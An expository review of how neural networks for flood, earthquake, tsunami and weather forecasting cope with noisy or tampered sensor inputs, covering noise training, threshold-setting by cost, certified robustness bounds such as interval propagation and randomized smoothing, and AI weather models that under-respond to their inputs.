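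Real gauge readings caused more trouble than random noise. When Tong and colleagues replaced the simulated readings for the April 2013 flood with the levels USGS recorded, the predictions improved at three gauges and got worse at the other three. At the DuPage gauge, the predicted peak came 11 hours early and about 0.3 m too high. The real readings differ systematically from the simulated ones, partly because the simulator gets the timing of the flood wrong and partly because converting a gauge's level to a water depth requires the right reference height. Training with errors that average to zero doesn't prepare a network for these systematic differences.

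### Simulated earthquakes with recorded noise

Neural networks that forecast river conditions can learn from years of gauge records. Great earthquakes and tsunamis are too rare for a comparable record to exist, so researchers simulate thousands of them with physical models and train networks on the results. The simulated seismograms lack the noise present in all real ones, so researchers usually add noise that instruments recorded when no earthquake was happening. Recorded noise includes features that randomly generated noise would lack, such as seasonal changes and disturbances that reach many stations at once.

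Earlier work had shown the value of training on real nuisance signals. Meier, Ross and colleagues (2019), in *Reliable Real-time Seismic Signal/Noise Discrimination with Machine Learning*, collected 374,000 recordings of local earthquakes and 946,000 sudden signals that had set off ShakeAlert's detector when no known earthquake was nearby. Human activity and faulty instruments caused many of these signals. From three seconds of data, their best networks reached 99.5 percent precision (the share of signals labelled as earthquakes that really were) and 99.3 percent recall (the share of earthquakes labelled correctly).

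The nuisance signals came from about 31 months of operation, at a rate of roughly 1,000 a day across Southern California. At their measured error rate, the networks would mistake two to five of these signals a day for an earthquake at a single station, but ShakeAlert at the time required detections at four or more stations. Most of the remaining mistakes involved wrongly labelled records or distant earthquakes. The networks did worst on distant earthquakes, which were rare in training, with only 7,500 recordings in the collection.

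*Instantaneous tracking of earthquake growth with elastogravity signals* (Licciardi, Bletery and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to a very weak signal. A large earthquake moves so much rock that it changes the local gravity field, and that change travels at the speed of light, far ahead of the P waves. It produces a seismometer signal of at most a few billionths of a metre per second squared, in a part of the recording that seismologists normally treat as noise. Licciardi and colleagues simulated 500,000 earthquakes off Japan and added noise from 259 days of recordings at the stations. For each earthquake, they used noise recorded at the same time at every station, to preserve disturbances shared between stations. They also silenced a random 5 percent of stations for each earthquake to imitate failures.

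For earthquakes that ended above magnitude 8.6, the network's running estimate was within 0.4 of the true magnitude more than 90 percent of the time, starting about 40 seconds after the earthquake began. In a replay of the real recordings of the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake of 2011, the estimate passed magnitude 8.0 after 53 seconds, about 8 seconds sooner than the best method using satellite positioning. It stayed within 0.3 of the true value from 55 seconds on and reached the correct final magnitude after about two minutes. Japan's operational warning system had estimated 8.1.

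Without noise, the network could estimate magnitudes reliably after about 15 seconds, but noise still made its estimates unreliable below magnitude 8.3, however much time passed. When Licciardi and colleagues replaced the Tohoku signal with pure noise, the estimate stayed at about 6.5. Estimates for real earthquakes between magnitude 7 and 8 were similar, or at least never exceeded 8.3. So the network handles noise well when the signal is large enough to detect, but otherwise it returns an estimate that looks harmless. Licciardi and colleagues propose running it alongside existing systems, which seems the only safe way to use it.

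Satellite positioning (GNSS) receivers measure how far the ground has moved. Unlike seismometers, they don't go off scale close to a huge earthquake, but their real-time readings have a noise floor of about 1 to 5 cm, according to *Detecting Earthquakes in Noisy Real-Time GNSS Data with Machine Learning* (Dybing, Melgar and colleagues, 2022). Simulated training data have worked for GNSS too. *Early warning for great earthquakes from characterization of crustal deformation patterns* (Lin, Melgar and colleagues, 2021) trained a network on simulated GNSS data. The network was 99 percent accurate and also accurately estimated the magnitudes of five real large earthquakes, a small sample because such earthquakes are rare. A successor in *Real-time fault tracking and ground motion prediction for large earthquakes* (Lin, Melgar and colleagues, 2023) gave a median warning of 35 to 40 seconds on simulated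 and real records.

A network trained without noise is riskier to apply to real data. In *Exploring a CNN Model for Earthquake Magnitude Estimation using HR-GNSS data*, Quinteros-Cartaya, Köhler and colleagues (2023) trained a network on clean simulations. Its typical magnitude errors were 0.07 to 0.11 on other simulations and, in the best cases, 0.09 to 0.33 on real earthquakes. The real recordings came from a database that had already excluded weak and noisy signals, so a live system would face worse signals. Noise is only one possible reason for the gap, because the real earthquakes came from several regions and the training simulations all came from Chile.

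In the most recent test, *Detecting earthquakes in noisy real-time GNSS data with deep learning*, Dybing, Melgar and colleagues (2026) used a network for a narrower task. They added real GNSS noise to simulated earthquakes and trained the network to recognise which stations are recording an earthquake. A conventional algorithm then estimates the magnitude from those stations only. This reduced the magnitude error by more than a simple filter on signal strength did. The method is a modest use of noise training and is easy to check, because the network only selects the stations and a known formula is used to calculate the magnitude.

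A network can amplify small input errors when it forecasts tsunamis. Mulia, Ueda and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning-based tsunami inundation prediction derived from offshore observations*, used 3,093 simulated tsunamis to train a network that predicts flood depths in seven Japanese coastal cities from the 150 S-net pressure sensors. For the 2011 tsunami, they added random errors to the inputs and ran 100 forecasts. Input errors of 1 cm produced a spread of up to 20 cm in the predicted depth on land, and errors of 10 cm produced a spread of up to 1.5 m.

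S-net has detected tsunamis smaller than 1 cm, so the lower figure may be closer to ordinary conditions. The network's input is the highest water level at each sensor over 20 minutes. Taking the highest of many noisy readings favours those with positive errors, so noise in the raw record would bias this input slightly upward. Mulia and colleagues added errors averaging to zero after picking the maximum, so their test does not include this bias.

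### How noisy inputs shrink the extremes

The main objection to noise training is that it makes a squared-error network underpredict the largest events. Suppose flood peaks on a river average 3 m with a variance of 4 m², and the only information about the next peak is an estimate, x, with a random error of variance 1 m². Let the forecast be 3 + b(x − 3). Its average squared error is

4(1 − b)² + b²

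The first part is the error from not fully following the real variation. The second is the noise that gets through, which is Bishop's penalty again, the noise variance times the squared sensitivity. The sum is smallest at b = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so the forecast moves only 80 percent as far from the average as the estimate does. When an 8 m flood is coming, the average forecast is 7 m.

This is correct as a best guess. Peaks of 7 m are more common than peaks of 9 m, so an estimate of 8 m is more likely to come from a smaller flood with a positive error than from a larger flood with a negative one. The harm comes from comparing the best guess with an alarm threshold meant for true levels. If the threshold is 7.5 m, the network misses an 8 m flood 73 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for the unprocessed estimate.

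More sensors reduce the shrinkage. With four independent estimates, the noise variance falls to 0.25 and the factor rises to 0.94. With sixteen, the factor is 0.98. This is a good argument for dense networks of gauges with independent errors.

Training with the wrong amount of noise can increase prediction error. If engineers train for a noise variance of 1 m² but the sensors in service have a variance of only 0.25 m², the network still uses b = 0.8, and its average squared error is 0.32 m², compared with 0.25 m² without noise training. If the sensors are worse than expected, with a variance of 4 m², noise training still reduces the error from 4 to 2.7 m². Many river prediction networks train on historical gauge readings that already contain the gauges' own errors, so adding more noise could easily make the total too high.

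The experiments fit this account but don't prove it. In the Manitoba thesis, noise increased the errors in peak flow more than the errors in total flow, as shrinkage would. But the thesis reports absolute errors, which don't show whether the forecast peaks were too low. Quinteros-Cartaya and colleagues' network overestimated the smallest earthquakes and, when it had only three minutes of data, underestimated the largest. They trained it without noise and attribute these errors to short recordings and a lack of examples. Missing information of any kind pulls the forecasts of a network trained on squared error towards the average.

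The clearest case is Licciardi and colleagues' network, which predicts a constant magnitude of 6.5 for earthquakes whose signals are hidden by noise. That value is near the middle of the range of magnitudes that the noise hides. Researchers have looked for a similar lack of response in the weather network FourCastNetv2, using a hurricane as the test case.

### Predicting a distribution and setting the threshold by cost

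Defenders of noise training reply that the fault lies in asking for a single number. A network can instead predict a distribution, for example by giving both a centre m and a spread s. Training then minimises

log s + (t − m)² / 2s²

The second term heavily penalizes a network that gives a small spread but is wrong, and the first term penalizes one that always gives a large spread.

For an estimate of 8 m in the flood example, the correct distribution is centred on 7 m with a standard deviation of 0.9 m, so the chance of a peak above 7.5 m is 29 percent. If missing a flood is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a warning is justified whenever that chance is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. The table compares three rules for this river, where 12 peaks in 1,000 exceed 7.5 m, and counts each false alarm as a loss of 1.

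| Warn when | Floods missed | Warnings that are false | Cost per 1,000 peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed estimate is above 7.5 m | 28% | 60% | 48 |
| Squared-error forecast is above 7.5 m | 66% | 30% | 82 |
| Chance of exceeding 7.5 m is above 1/11 | 18% | 69% | 45 |

The squared-error forecast does worst, although it is the most accurate on average. The probability rule does best, but only slightly better than using the unprocessed estimate without the network. It also produces many false alarms, because the noise has destroyed information that no choice of threshold can recover.

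If the noise never changes, engineers can get the same result without a distribution by lowering the alarm threshold on the squared-error forecast from 7.5 m to 6.3 m. A single fixed threshold stops working when the noise varies. If a storm disables some gauges and the noise variance rises to 4, the right threshold for a network trained at that noise level is 5.6 m. A network that gives a separate spread for each forecast can handle both situations with a single rule.

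Existing systems account for noise and uncertainty only in part. Google's flood LSTM outputs a distribution for each hour, while C-STRIDE gives one depth per cell, with no calibrated uncertainty. Zhang and Zhang trained their earthquake networks on 355,001 composite events assembled from real recordings, including the noise. The networks output curves that resemble probability distributions, and the system reports an earthquake when the detection curve peaks above 0.7 and the location curve peaks above 0.6.

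The researchers chose the system's thresholds by looking at test samples, without weighing the harm of missed events against that of false alarms. On the day of the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquake in California, the system raised no false alarms above magnitude 3 but missed 15 of 106 earthquakes of that size, probably because the earthquakes came so close together. A user who feared missed events more than false alarms might have preferred lower thresholds.

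The predicted probabilities also depend on how common extreme events are in the training data. Licciardi and colleagues made every magnitude from 5.5 to 10 equally common, although in nature a magnitude 9 earthquake is about a thousand times rarer than a magnitude 6. This keeps the network from shrinking every estimate towards the small earthquakes that dominate real catalogues. But if such a network output probabilities, it would greatly overstate the chance of a giant earthquake unless someone corrected its output for the true frequencies.

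The predicted probabilities are difficult to check because hazardous events are rare. In the flood example, only 12 of a thousand peaks are above the threshold. A river with one major peak a year would take about 80 years to produce one of these, so its gauge record alone would hardly be enough to tell whether a predicted 9 percent chance was really 9 percent or 3 percent.

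## The view that the worst possible input error must be bounded

Noise training reduces the average harm from sensor errors, but people can die in the rare cases when a warning fails. Some researchers therefore want a proof instead of a failure rate. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, argue that safety-critical systems need formal guarantees about how their networks behave. A certified bound, for example, is a proved limit on how far the output can move for any input error up to a stated size.

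Suppose the forecast is 4.8 m, the alarm threshold is 5.0 m and the certified bound is 0.15 m. The correct readings lie within the stated error of the actual ones, so they would have given a forecast of at most 4.95 m. The forecaster therefore knows, without any record of past river levels, that sensor error of the stated size has not suppressed a warning.

Simulation can't give the same assurance as a bound. It takes about 3 million simulated forecasts without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance of a wrong warning is below one in a million, and the result still depends on the assumed error distribution. Engineers seldom know how the errors of a hundred gauges vary together. A bound requires only a limit on the size of each error, which engineers more often know from the manufacturer's specification or regular checks.

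A search that finds no harmful error also doesn't prove that none exists. The usual search starts from several random points and repeatedly adjusts the input in the direction that harms the prediction most. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. A network recognised a handwritten eight, and 200 search steps with ten restarts found no small change to the image that would change its answer. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same size limit that made the network classify the eight as a two.

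### Random error against worst-case error

For a linear response, an input error e changes the output by

g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + g_d e_d

where d is the number of inputs and the g's are their sensitivities. Let the total size of the error be its length, ‖e‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squares. The change in the output can never exceed ‖g‖‖e‖. It reaches that limit when the error is aligned with the gradient, so that each reading is wrong in proportion to its own sensitivity and every error pushes the output the same way.

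If the errors in the d inputs are independent, each with standard deviation s, the error vector has a length of about s√d. The output's standard deviation is only s‖g‖, where g is the vector of input sensitivities, because most of the errors cancel. An error vector of the same length aligned with g moves the output by s√d‖g‖. This is √d times as far, or 100 times with 10,000 inputs, whatever the individual sensitivities are.

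A network might use 100 hourly readings from each of 100 rain gauges, with its forecast rising by 0.0002 m for each extra millimetre in any reading. One extra millimetre at every gauge in one hour raises the forecast by 0.02 m, as in the earlier flood example. Independent, zero-mean errors with a standard deviation of 1 mm in all 10,000 readings produce a forecast error with a standard deviation of only 0.02 m, but if every reading is 1 mm too high, the forecast rises by 2 m. When the forecast is 0.2 m below the alarm threshold, random noise would have to produce a ten-standard-deviation error to cause a false alarm, which is extremely unlikely. But an extra 0.1 mm in every reading would raise the forecast to the threshold.

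This is a property of having many inputs and isn't peculiar to neural networks. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, note that for a linear classifier, the failure rate under random noise determines the distance to the nearest failure:

distance = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each input, μ is the failure rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If the failure rate is 1 percent at σ = 0.1, the nearest failure is at a distance of 0.23. With three inputs, the random noise has a typical length of 0.17, and most of it is shorter than the distance to the nearest failure. With 3,072 inputs, the typical length is 5.5, about 24 times that distance. Ford and colleagues searched for the nearest failures of several image networks and found them at roughly the distances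 the formula predicts. Training with noise moved those failures farther away, so it also gives some protection against worst-case errors.

A small input error can change a classifier's answer without pointing in exactly the worst direction. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied the worst errors within a random subspace of m dimensions. For a classifier with d inputs, the error needed to change the answer is then about √(d/m) times the smallest possible one. With 10,000 inputs, the factor is 10 when m = 100, compared with 100 for a single random direction. They proved this for linear classifiers and for others whose decision boundary curves only slightly, and experiments on image networks agreed with the result.

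Few studies have run worst-case tests on environmental LSTMs. In *Identifying Trustworthiness Challenges in Deep Learning Models for Continental-Scale Water Quality Prediction*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested an LSTM that predicts 20 measures of water quality in 482 US river basins from a year of daily weather, river flow and other data. They scored it with the Kling–Gupta efficiency, where 1 is perfect. Worst-case input errors of 10 to 20 percent reduced the median score by 2.3 percent for water temperature and by 27.1 percent for suspended sediment. For ammonia and ammonium, the loss was 16.5 percent, less than the 21.7 percent they measured after adding outliers to 10 percent of the inputs. The two tests used errors of different sizes, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a few crude errors can do as much damage as carefully chosen small ones. A later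 test on German rivers compared an LSTM with physical models under worst-case errors.

### Deliberate tampering with weather data

Somebody who tampers with sensor data can choose the worst error. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) examines this risk for GenCast, Google's neural network weather model. Changes to less than 0.1 percent of the measurements, small enough to pass for natural noise, made GenCast predict false extreme events or miss real ones. A statistical test detected fewer than 3.1 percent of the changes, even under assumptions that favoured the defender.

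Imgrund and colleagues conclude that weather agencies should delay large-scale deployment of AI weather models unless they can fully trust their data sources, because no certifiably robust weather models were available. Checking each predicted extreme against a physical model wouldn't be enough, since a storm missing from the forecast would not be checked. Their experiment assumed full knowledge of the model and altered the gridded estimate of the atmosphere instead of the raw readings, so it may overstate how easily an outsider could manipulate a forecast. It is still good evidence that a model can be very accurate on average and make large errors when its inputs are slightly wrong.

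### A Lipschitz constant

The simplest certified bound is a Lipschitz constant, a number L for which

|f(x + e) − f(x)| ≤ L‖e‖

for every input x and every error e. Engineers can calculate one for a layered network by finding the most that each layer can stretch an error and multiplying these factors together. A ReLU unit never stretches an error, because its slope is either 0 or 1.

Consider a tiny invented network that forecasts the river level at a town from two upstream gauges, u and v:

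h₁ = ReLU(u + v)
h₂ = ReLU(u − v)
forecast = ½h₁ + ½h₂

If u reads 4.8 m and v reads 4.2 m, then h₁ is 9.0, h₂ is 0.6 and the forecast is 4.8 m. The first layer stretches any error by a factor of at most √2, and the second by at most √½, so L = 1. Suppose each gauge may be wrong by up to 12 cm because its support has settled. The combined error is then at most √(0.12² + 0.12²) = 0.17 m, so the forecast stays below 4.97 m. The threshold is 5.0 m, so gauge errors of this size can't cause a false alarm.

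The method works much less well on larger networks because the error that one layer stretches most is seldom the error that the next layer stretches most. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes such bounds as very loose for networks flexible enough to do difficult tasks. An LSTM is especially difficult because the calculation multiplies the factors for every time step. If each step could stretch an error by 10 percent, a week of hourly steps would give a constant of 1.1¹⁶⁸, or about 9 million.

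### Interval propagation

Interval propagation replaces each number in the network with a range and works out the range of the output, layer by layer. Gowal and colleagues describe each range by its centre μ and radius r. A layer with weights W and offsets b converts them to

new centre = Wμ + b
new radius = |W|r

where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. The ReLU then acts on the two ends of each range. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

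In the two-gauge example, both readings have a radius of 0.12 m, so h₁ and h₂ each have a radius of 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24. The forecast's radius is ½ × 0.24 + ½ × 0.24 = 0.24 m, so its range is 4.56 to 5.04 m. That range crosses the alarm threshold, so interval propagation can't rule out a false alarm.

None is possible, however. Both hidden units stay positive over the whole range, so the forecast is ½(u + v) + ½(u − v), which equals u and never exceeds 4.92 m. The interval calculation gives a higher figure because it uses the highest value of v in h₁ and the lowest in h₂, and a single reading can't be both.

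More sophisticated methods track how each unit depends on the inputs, so that v cancels as it should. Where this isn't precise enough, they split the problem into smaller pieces and bound each one. α,β-CROWN, the program that won the 2025 competition, uses both techniques.

Gowal and colleagues instead changed the training, adding a penalty based on the worst outputs in the computed ranges so that the network learned weights for which interval propagation gives tight bounds. For handwritten digits with small perturbations, only 2.23 percent of images lacked a proof of correct classification. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the figure was 68 percent. That was the best result at the time, but proofs for only a third of forecasts would give users of a warning system little reassurance.

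### Randomized smoothing of an alarm

Randomized smoothing gives a bound for a yes/no decision without any knowledge of the network's structure. The system makes many copies of the readings, adds random noise to each, runs the network on every copy and takes a majority vote. Cohen and colleagues proved that if a share p of all possible noisy copies gives the winning answer, no input error shorter than

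R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the vote, where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise.

The proof considers every classifier that gives the winning answer with probability p and finds the one that a given error e changes most easily. That classifier has a flat decision boundary at right angles to e. The error reduces its share of winning votes to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖e‖/σ), and every other classifier keeps at least that share. The share remains above one half as long as ‖e‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

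Suppose an alarm uses a week of hourly river levels (168 readings), and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m is added to each reading. If 99 percent of the noisy copies give "no alarm", the certified distance is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 m. This covers an error of up to 23 cm in a single reading, or a bias of up to 1.8 cm in all 168 readings, since 0.018 × √168 = 0.23.

No computer can run every possible noisy copy, so p must be estimated from a sample, allowing for chance. If the network gives "no alarm" for all 1,000 copies in a sample, then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9 percent confidence, and the certified distance is 0.25 m. Getting the same result for 100,000 copies takes a hundred times more computing but increases the distance by only about half, to 0.38 m.

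One advantage of smoothing for warning systems is that the theorem holds for any function. It therefore applies to an LSTM as easily as to a ReLU network, and the function can include the data checks that run before the network. But the added noise hides real detail. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues used a network with 67 percent accuracy and certified that it would classify 49 percent of images correctly despite errors of length up to 0.5. To certify against errors of length up to 3, they had to use four times as much noise, which reduced the network's ordinary accuracy to 44 percent and the certified share to 12 percent.

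### Certificates for a predicted level

River forecasts are numbers, and certificates for numerical predictions have been studied less than certificates for categories. An early example for sensor readings is the fault detector that Hashemi and colleagues published in 2021, which has a proven limit on its false alarm rate. They tested it with ranges that contain each reading's noise 95 percent of the time. In a simulated pair of water tanks, the limit was 22.6 percent, and the detector raised no false alarms. In a simulation of a slider on a rotating beam, the limit was 14.3 percent and the actual rate was 0.7 percent.

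Faults raised the detector's alarm rate to 25 percent on the slider, when the sensor readings were shifted by about twice the noise's standard deviation, and to 58 percent on a tank whose drain was partly blocked. Training on noisy data also gave a narrower proved range of predictions than training on clean data, so it can make a network easier to certify. But the networks had at most 25 hidden units, and a false-alarm limit twenty times the actual rate is little help in setting a threshold.

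Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, extend smoothing to numerical predictions. The system averages the network's outputs over the noisy copies instead of taking a vote. If the outputs have variance C, the average can't move by more than ε for any input error shorter than

R = σ√(ln(1 + ε²/C))

With noise of 0.1 m, a tolerance ε of 0.2 m and an output standard deviation of 0.1 m, R is 0.1 × √(ln 5) ≈ 0.13 m.

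Zhang and Frank also prove that, given the variance and gradient of the smoothed forecast, the worst error in their bound is aligned with the gradient. Using both the variance and the gradient improves the bound. If the invented network is linear and its gradient has length 1, the formula that uses both gives 0.2 m, which is the true limit. The first formula gives a smaller value because it has to hold for every function with the same variance, including some that change much more abruptly.

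The method was tested on networks that estimate the angle of a rotated digit and the age of a face, not on sensor series. For the digits, the errors found by search were on average 3.4 times as long as the certified distance, though the search may have missed shorter ones. In two of 100 cases, the search found a harmful error inside the certified distance, because the method estimates the variance and gradient from samples and can get them wrong. The certificate therefore holds only at a stated confidence level, and a warning system would need a much higher level than the 90 to 95 percent used in these tests.

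Other recent work certifies different properties. *Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression* (2026) notes that certifying an exact numerical prediction is practically impossible and defines a new kind of guarantee instead. In *GeoCert*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) present a certified forecasting method and test it on electricity, weather, traffic and other data. The certificates mainly cover whether forecasts obey given constraints, such as physical laws, and forecasts met the strict constraints about 92 percent of the time. Meeting such constraints does not guarantee accuracy, since a river forecast can conserve water and still be a metre too low because a gauge was wrong.

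In the 2025 edition of the yearly verification competition, the problems closest to hazard forecasting came from Collins Aerospace, whose networks estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor time series. They have 60,000 to 262,000 weights and 400 to 800 inputs. Google's two flood LSTMs, with 128 cells each, together have at least 130,000 weights, so their size alone would not rule out a proof. But the Collins robustness problems let only 2 to 16 inputs vary, while a flood network needs a bound for errors in all of its inputs. None of the competition's 25 sets of problems included an LSTM, although several of the competing programs can handle recurrent networks. Kaulen and colleagues still describe verification as an open problem.

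### Does nature choose the worst error?

The main objection to worst-case bounds is that errors caused by weather and worn-out electronics aren't chosen to do the most harm. In the example with 10,000 rain readings, independent errors would have to produce a result 100 standard deviations from the average to match the worst case. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, give some experimental support for it. When they allowed only worst-case errors that kept the input within the range of natural examples on an artificial image task, 90 percent of the failures disappeared. Most of the remaining failures were borderline cases that a person would also find difficult.

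The best reply is that a shared fault can line up with the gradient without anyone intending it. Suppose 2 mm of rain falls every hour for 100 hours, and wind makes all 100 gauges read 10 percent, or 0.2 mm, too low each hour. An error of that size is within the usual range for rain. The forecast in the example is equally sensitive to every reading, so these errors lie exactly in the worst direction and make the forecast 0.4 m too low. Independent errors of the same size would scatter the forecast by only 4 mm.

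The same gale could leave a different network's prediction unchanged. If the network relied on differences between gauges, so that half its sensitivities were positive and half negative, the shared error would cancel. Its worst case would require a particular half of the gauges to read high and the other half low, which no ordinary storm would cause. So whether the worst case is realistic depends on the network as well as the instruments.

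This suggests bounding only error patterns that have a plausible cause. For the 100 gauges, engineers might allow a shared bias of up to 0.2 mm plus independent errors of 1 mm. The bias can move the forecast by up to 0.4 m, and the effect of the independent errors stays within 0.08 m except about once in 16,000 forecasts. The total is 0.48 m, compared with 2.4 m if errors of 1.2 mm could all push the forecast in the same direction. The smaller figure is far more useful to a forecaster, but it isn't a pure worst-case guarantee because it assumes that part of the error is independent. It also doesn't cover tampering, which calls for the full worst-case bound.

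### Bounds that are too loose or too narrow

Warnings based on a loose bound can produce too many false alarms. If the authorities warn whenever the forecast plus its bound exceeds 5.0 m, a bound of 0.24 m means warning when the forecast is above 4.76 m, and a bound of 2 m means warning when it is above 3.0 m. On many rivers, the 2 m bound would cause constant false alarms. The authorities could instead use the bound only to select forecasts for a person to review, although with a very loose bound they would select nearly all of them.

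Better mathematics can tighten a loose limit, as in the two-gauge example, where the limit falls from 5.04 m to 4.92 m. It can't lower a limit that reflects the network's actual sensitivity. An extra millimetre in every rain reading really does change the prediction by 2 m, so even a perfect method would give the same number. The only remedies are to make the network less sensitive, improve the gauges or find other data to check them against.

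A proof also covers only the errors its designer specified. The bound for gauges that are wrong by up to 12 cm doesn't apply to a gauge that sticks at last week's level or that a flood carries away. Designers can widen the limits to include such faults, but allowing a river gauge to read anything from zero to its maximum usually makes the bound too wide to use. The formal methods in ISO/IEC 24029-2 likewise depend on somebody choosing the right range of inputs.

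Even a tight bound over the right errors limits only how much those errors can change the forecast, not how far the forecast is from the true river level. If the network would predict 4.0 m from perfect readings and the river is going to reach 6.0 m, a certified bound of 0.1 m guarantees that the forecast will not exceed 4.1 m, so the warning will fail. Penalising worst-case changes during training can make this problem worse, because a network can most easily reduce the penalty by responding less to its inputs. For example, a network that always predicts 3 m would miss every flood, even though its Lipschitz constant of zero is the best possible certificate.

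## The view that a network can respond too little to its inputs

The network that always predicts 3 m is an extreme case, but any network can have a milder form of this fault. In the earlier example of flood peaks that average 3 m, the forecast was 3 + b(x − 3), and the best choice was b = 0.94 when the estimate x had a typical error of 0.5 m. In a network with b = 0.94, noise moves the forecast by about 0.47 m, and an 8 m flood produces a forecast of 7.7 m. In a network with b = 0.2, noise moves the forecast by only 0.1 m, but the same flood produces a forecast of 4 m. The second network would score as almost five times as robust as the first on a test that only adds noise and measures the change in the forecast.

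A network with many inputs can remove much of the noise and keep the signal, because independent errors jump from one reading to the next while real weather mostly varies smoothly. Steady output could therefore mean either that the network is filtering out errors or that it is returning to typical patterns regardless of the readings. Most of the evidence comes from AI weather models, which are neural networks that take in a map of the whole atmosphere, predict the map a few hours later, and use that prediction as their next input.

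### Hurricane Florence with noise added

Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, tested whether NVIDIA's AI model FourCastNetv2 could still follow a hurricane when its starting data were noisy. The model describes the atmosphere with 73 variables, including wind, temperature, humidity and pressure, at grid points about 25 km apart. The researchers started it from reconstructed weather data for 13 September 2018, the day before Florence reached North Carolina, and ran it for 84 hours in six-hour steps.

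They added an independent, normally distributed error to every variable at every grid point. At the 10 percent noise level, the standard deviation of the error was 10 percent of the variable's own. They used levels from 2 to 50 percent, as well as clean data, and ran 30 forecasts at each level. They took the point of lowest sea-level pressure as the centre of the storm.

With up to 10 percent noise, the forecast tracks were about as accurate as without noise. They got worse from 20 percent, although even at 50 percent the storm moved in roughly the right direction. The forecast storm was too weak and faded too early at every noise level, including zero, so noise can't be the cause. Lizerbram and colleagues cite two earlier studies, of Storm Ciarán in Europe and of the 2023 Pacific typhoon season, in which AI models also predicted tracks well but underestimated intensity.

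A hurricane's track is probably easier to predict than its intensity. *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (2024) notes that large-scale winds largely steer a hurricane, and a pattern that wide survives both noise and smoothing. The intense core is much smaller. A robustness test that scored only the track would have missed the error in intensity, which matters most to people deciding whether to evacuate.

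The pressure errors are a more direct sign of a return to typical patterns. With 5 percent noise or less, the errors spread out during the forecast, as forecast errors normally do. With 20 percent or more, their final spread was narrower than that of the noise Lizerbram and colleagues had added, which suggests that the network was moving towards common pressure values.

The researchers then replaced the entire starting state with random numbers drawn from four distributions. Within 84 hours, the network had turned each random state into a smooth, coherent map of sea-level pressure, and most other variables behaved the same way. But surface pressure stayed mostly random, and relative humidity high in the atmosphere kept some negative values, which are physically impossible.

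This evidence comes from one storm and one model, and independent noise is the easiest kind to remove. A storm 500 km wide covers about 300 grid points, so most of the noise averages out, as it did in the C-STRIDE rainfall test. Errors in real starting states extend over much larger areas than one grid point, so the model may not tolerate a real error of the same size, even though it tolerated 10 percent noise in this test.

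Although the network barely reacted to the other kind of noise, noise with a shifted mean made its forecasts diverge and become nonsensical within a few steps. Lizerbram and colleagues tentatively attribute this to standardization, in which the software subtracts a fixed average from each variable and divides by a fixed standard deviation. A shift leaves the standardized inputs off-centre, and the offset may then grow as it passes through the network. The smallest shift they tried was 2 percent of each variable's average. For an air temperature of 288 K, that is almost 6 °C everywhere on Earth, far more than any plausible instrument bias.

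### Weather from a picture of a cat

In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave Aurora, a weather network with 1.3 billion weights, a picture of a cat in place of its surface and atmospheric data. After about 50 six-hour steps, or 12 days, Aurora was producing realistic weather that followed the seasons.

They also ran several models on real data with added noise as large as each variable's normal variation. Aurora and SFNO, the design behind FourCastNetv2, removed the noise and then produced realistic weather. Pangu-Weather reduced the noise, but its forecasts settled into unrealistic maps. The noise severely disrupted the forecasts of GraphCast and AIFS. So some AI models produce realistic weather from almost any input, but not all neural networks do.

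Such a forecast is dangerous for a warning service because it looks normal. A forecast that starts from an image of a cat can show convincing storms, but it contains no information about next week's storms. Over the first ten days, the difference between the noisy and clean forecasts shrank as the networks removed the noise, then grew as the two forecasts developed different weather. A forecaster looking at two realistic maps couldn't tell which one had started from bad data.

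In another experiment, Lehmann and colleagues gave Aurora and AIFS the real weather of 1 January 2021 but labelled it 1 June. Within days, the forecasts moved towards June weather. June sunshine would also warm a real January atmosphere, but not that fast. This result is better evidence of under-response than the noise tests, because the January data were correct and there was no noise for the networks to remove.

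The stable networks weren't simply replaying old weather, however. Aurora produced five different sequences from five random starts. Lehmann and colleagues also compared the forecast maps with the training record. They found the maps about as far from their closest match as from their second closest, whereas a memorised map would be much closer to the first. Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026), in *The physics of AI weather models*, asked whether AI models may be solving physical equations of their own, and found evidence that models with different designs represent the atmosphere in similar ways. A network that has learned rules allowing only realistic weather might well turn noise into weather without ignoring good data.

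A network can produce realistic weather that is still too mild. Lehmann and colleagues ran Aurora, SFNO and a third stable model for ten years and compared the first four years with the real record. The models produced between 0.7 and 1.1 times the real number of hot events, and most of the ratios were below 1. Aurora's hot events were also too cool.

### The butterfly effect

Filtering out small differences is harmful if some of them matter, and in the atmosphere they eventually do. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes how a tiny error grows in three stages. It first grows extremely fast where air is rising and rain is forming, so that within 6 to 12 hours the forecast clouds no longer match the real ones. Waves and outflowing air then carry the error away from the clouds. Finally, it grows within large weather systems,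 doubling about once a day, until the forecast has lost all skill after about two weeks.

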